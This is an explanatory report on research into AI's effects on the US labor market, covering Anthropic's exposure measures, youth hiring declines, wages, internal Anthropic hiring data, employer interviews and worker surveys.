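Once a task passes the usage threshold, all the time programmers spend on it enters the calculation behind the 75% figure, whether most of them use Claude for it or only a few. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of US programming. The measure also leaves out other companies' models, so an occupation whose workers mostly use ChatGPT could look less exposed than it is.

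Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure of observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation as exposed as programming (75%) would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. Theoretical exposure alone showed no such link, which suggests that the usage data add information that theoretical exposure lacks. But the link is slight, and it is with forecast growth rather than actual job losses.

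### Who works in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with no exposure, using survey data from August to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most exposed workers earned 47% more on average. About 17% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed workers, and the share of women was 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed group.

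Highly educated workers, who seem well placed to gain from Claude, are therefore also more exposed to losing work to it. But exposed workers differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. They include both financial analysts and data entry keyers, and a data entry keyer may have neither a graduate's pay nor much prospect of moving into better work.

The high share of women is surprising, since they made up only 12% of respondents in Anthropic's June survey of regular Claude users. The difference may be partly because workers can be exposed to Claude without using it themselves. For example, a customer service representative's exposure rises when companies build Claude into software that answers customers.

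### The unemployment test

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to see whether exposed workers were losing their jobs. Unemployed people in the survey report their last occupation, so the researchers could match them to an exposure score. They chose unemployment over job advertisements because a fall in openings for one role may be offset by openings in a related one.

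They compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among exposed workers) − (change among unexposed workers)

For example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.4% among unexposed workers, the estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points. Subtracting the change among unexposed workers removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as an ordinary recession. It would also remove any rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in both groups.

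The method assumes that, without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption failed badly during the pandemic, when workers with in-person jobs, which tend to have low exposure, lost work much more often. Since then, unemployment in the two groups has moved largely in parallel. Massenkoff and McCrory's estimated effect since ChatGPT's release was a small increase in unemployment that they could not distinguish from zero.

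The test could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it would have picked up what the researchers call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3% to 6%. But it could easily miss job losses below one percentage point, which in a US labor force of about 170 million is more than 400,000 people in the most exposed quarter.

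McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, according to the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June.

### Job starts among young people

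Unemployment figures can miss people who are looking for their first job, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Some also give up looking or go back to school, and then no longer count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month.

About 2% of younger workers started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for highly exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022. The same rate didn't fall for workers over 25.

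The 14% drop is barely statistically significant. The survey asks people about their jobs month by month, and one wrong answer about an occupation or employer can look like a new job. Few people start a new job each month, so these mistakes can skew the result. Young people who didn't enter exposed occupations may also have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or returned to education. The published chart briefly appeared to show the opposite result, because the labels for the two groups were reversed until Anthropic corrected them on 8 March, according to TechInformed.

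Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for US employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

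Total employment among young people fell by only about 2%, much less than the 19% figure might suggest. The two most exposed groups of occupations had held 57% of young people's jobs, so their decline lowered the total by about six percentage points, but growth in other occupations offset most of that loss. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations.

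The gap came from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers, by choice or otherwise, has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing existing young staff with AI, that rate should have risen.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which might have hurt some occupations more than others, and many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home. The table shows how their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when they account for such differences, using firms observed since 2018.

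| Differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Researchers usually consider an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Accounting for interest rates and home working barely changes the result, but accounting for education halves the gap and leaves it too uncertain to rule out chance.

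If employers cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller gap after adjusting for education is the better estimate. But if graduate jobs did worse because AI does the sort of work graduates learn to do, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a general slump in graduate hiring can't easily explain all of the gap.

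The timing also makes these trends harder to interpret. More and less exposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative positions. Hiring has since slowed for workers of all ages, which hurts people entering the labor market most. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, perhaps because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

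The best evidence that AI played a role comes from the Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels to separate occupations where people mostly automate work with Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it (augmentation). When they considered automation, augmentation and total usage together, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. This link weakened with age. More augmentation went with slightly higher employment growth among workers over 40.

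A general slowdown in hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The labels are imperfect, especially for the API. But the main results use an early release of the Index that covered only chat, and later data that included the API gave similar results. The gap also persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in programming jobs doesn't fully explain it.

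### Graduates, France and Canada

A shortage of entry-level jobs in exposed occupations has not clearly raised unemployment among new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that their unemployment was not unusually high for the season in June, July and August 2026, when many graduates are searching for work. It had also not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

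Fairlie and Wu then added people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still didn't rise significantly in 2026. Their result is compatible with the payroll data if many young people who would have become programmers or analysts found other work. It doesn't show whether that work pays as well or uses what they studied.

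The pattern in France looks similar to the one in the US. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while total headcount had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown. In the US payroll data, by contrast, young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

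### Wages

There is little direct evidence on whether AI has changed pay, and the available studies disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted headcount rather than base pay. One would expect this early on, since employers can stop hiring much more easily than they can cut current employees' wages. Base pay also excludes bonuses and company shares, which can matter a lot in technology jobs.

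*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports downward pressure on wages in highly exposed occupations since 2023. Its difference-in-differences design controls for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect every occupation in a given year. The paper estimates the loss at $28 billion a year or more across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

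If Apollo is right, the loss to these workers is considerable. But its method can't rule out other changes that affected the exposed occupations at the same time, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. Juniors also earn less, so hiring fewer of them should raise an occupation's average pay, which could hide a pay cut in some data. For now, the evidence for lower hiring is much stronger than the evidence for lower wages.

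The wage figures in the Economic Index can't settle this, because they change only with the mix of tasks people bring to Claude.

### Hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic, which uses AI for nearly everything, published a study of its own staff in October 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the AI agents that employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees spent more of their time checking what the agents were doing, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge.

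Juniors fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff between early 2025 and 2026, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). But the company tripled in size, so the number of juniors may well have doubled. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, 21 juniors in a staff of 100 would have become 42 in a staff of 300.

In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

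A fast-growing company may have other reasons to prefer experienced people. For example, it needs managers for its new teams and can attract senior staff who would once have considered it too risky. The study came out shortly before Anthropic was expected to list its shares, and outside researchers questioned its framing and the motives behind it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a report in the *Guardian*. A company that sells AI to employers has an interest in showing that the AI saves them labor.

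Anthropic suggests that its experience could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That experience may help predict which jobs will change first, but it is a poor guide to how fast other employers will follow, because few of them have staff who know AI as well and even fewer are tripling in size.

### Interviews at 58 companies

In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of a wider range of employers, for which Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and publishers. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position.

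Neely writes that most of the reductions were at companies that planned to expand with fewer new employees than they would once have hired. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an AI agent to check documents against its rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts, because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves.

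In the second example, a company can save money by having executives run database queries instead of hiring juniors. But people learn which results to distrust by writing queries for a few years. If the company hires no juniors, it will have fewer people with that experience when its senior analysts leave.

In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. US payroll and household surveys would miss many of these losses, so the finding of few layoffs applies mainly to the companies' own employees in the US.

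Anthropic chose the companies to cover a range of industries, not to represent the economy. All were US customers of Anthropic, so they are likely to be ahead of others in using AI and to think well of it. The interviews are good evidence of *how* companies reduce hiring, but the two-thirds figure can't be applied to employers in general.

Companies that hire less because of AI can still be growing. For example, a firm that had planned to grow by 15% might grow by only 10%. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that employment at firms rose by 10% in the two years after they adopted business AI tools, mainly at those that spent the most on AI per worker. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because successful firms are more likely to have money to spend on AI.

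Workers' accounts also suggest that direct job losses are uncommon. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in July and August 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited it with a promotion or other advancement. If the 3% held for the whole labor force, it would still be about five million people. Workers also often don't know why their employer let them go, and the survey can't count jobs that companies never advertised.

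### Who worries about losing work

People in more exposed occupations worry more about their jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to analyze open-ended answers from users of personal accounts. Each increase of ten percentage points in observed exposure went with a 1.3-point increase in the share of people who said AI was already replacing their role or soon would. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

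Early-career workers were much more worried than senior ones. Among people who said who benefited from their AI productivity gains, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. These figures depend on what people happened to mention, and Claude often had to guess their occupation or career stage from passing remarks.

In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, which Anthropic says is slightly below the usual annual rate of job loss in the US. Of those 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, so about 4% of all respondents expected to lose their job at least partly because of it. Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues. More than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job at over 60%.

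That view of junior jobs is far bleaker than the payroll data support so far. Young people in exposed occupations have had trouble getting hired, but those who already have jobs haven't been leaving them at a higher rate. The respondents may be expecting a change that hasn't happened yet, or they may be overestimating it because they use AI so much.

Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Asked what share it could already do, people with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents often mentioned judgment, knowledge of the situation, building trust and managing people. The most experienced respondents were especially likely to mention the last two.

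Surveys link heavy Claude use to both more and less worry about work. In the survey of 81,000 users, people who reported the largest speedups were more anxious about their jobs than those who reported moderate ones. People whom AI had slowed down were also more anxious, such as artists and writers who found it of little use and feared it would take their market. In the June survey, people who handed over more of their work to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a job. These results measure different things, speedup and delegation, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to begin with. Anthropic found much the same result for delegation after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

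### McCrory and Amodei

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given very different accounts of how AI will affect jobs. In May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By May 2026, he was suggesting that people might do more of whatever part of their job AI couldn't do. A month later, he said that lasting job loss might be inherent to the technology, and called for measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

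McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labor market. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory added, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory's main reason is that AI's abilities are uneven. Every O*NET occupation includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

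McCrory's data describe what had happened by mid-2026, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Unemployment has not risen so far, which counts against the early end of that forecast but can't refute the rest. McCrory also accepts that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. An Anthropic policy paper similarly warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labor if its capabilities keep advancing.

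They disagree most clearly about the next few years. Unemployment would have to more than double from its June 2026 level in under four years to reach even 10% by May 2030. If McCrory is right about the first of those years, the whole increase would have to come in the remaining three. Hiring of young workers is likely to give an earlier sign than the unemployment rate, because hiring has already weakened while unemployment has not risen.
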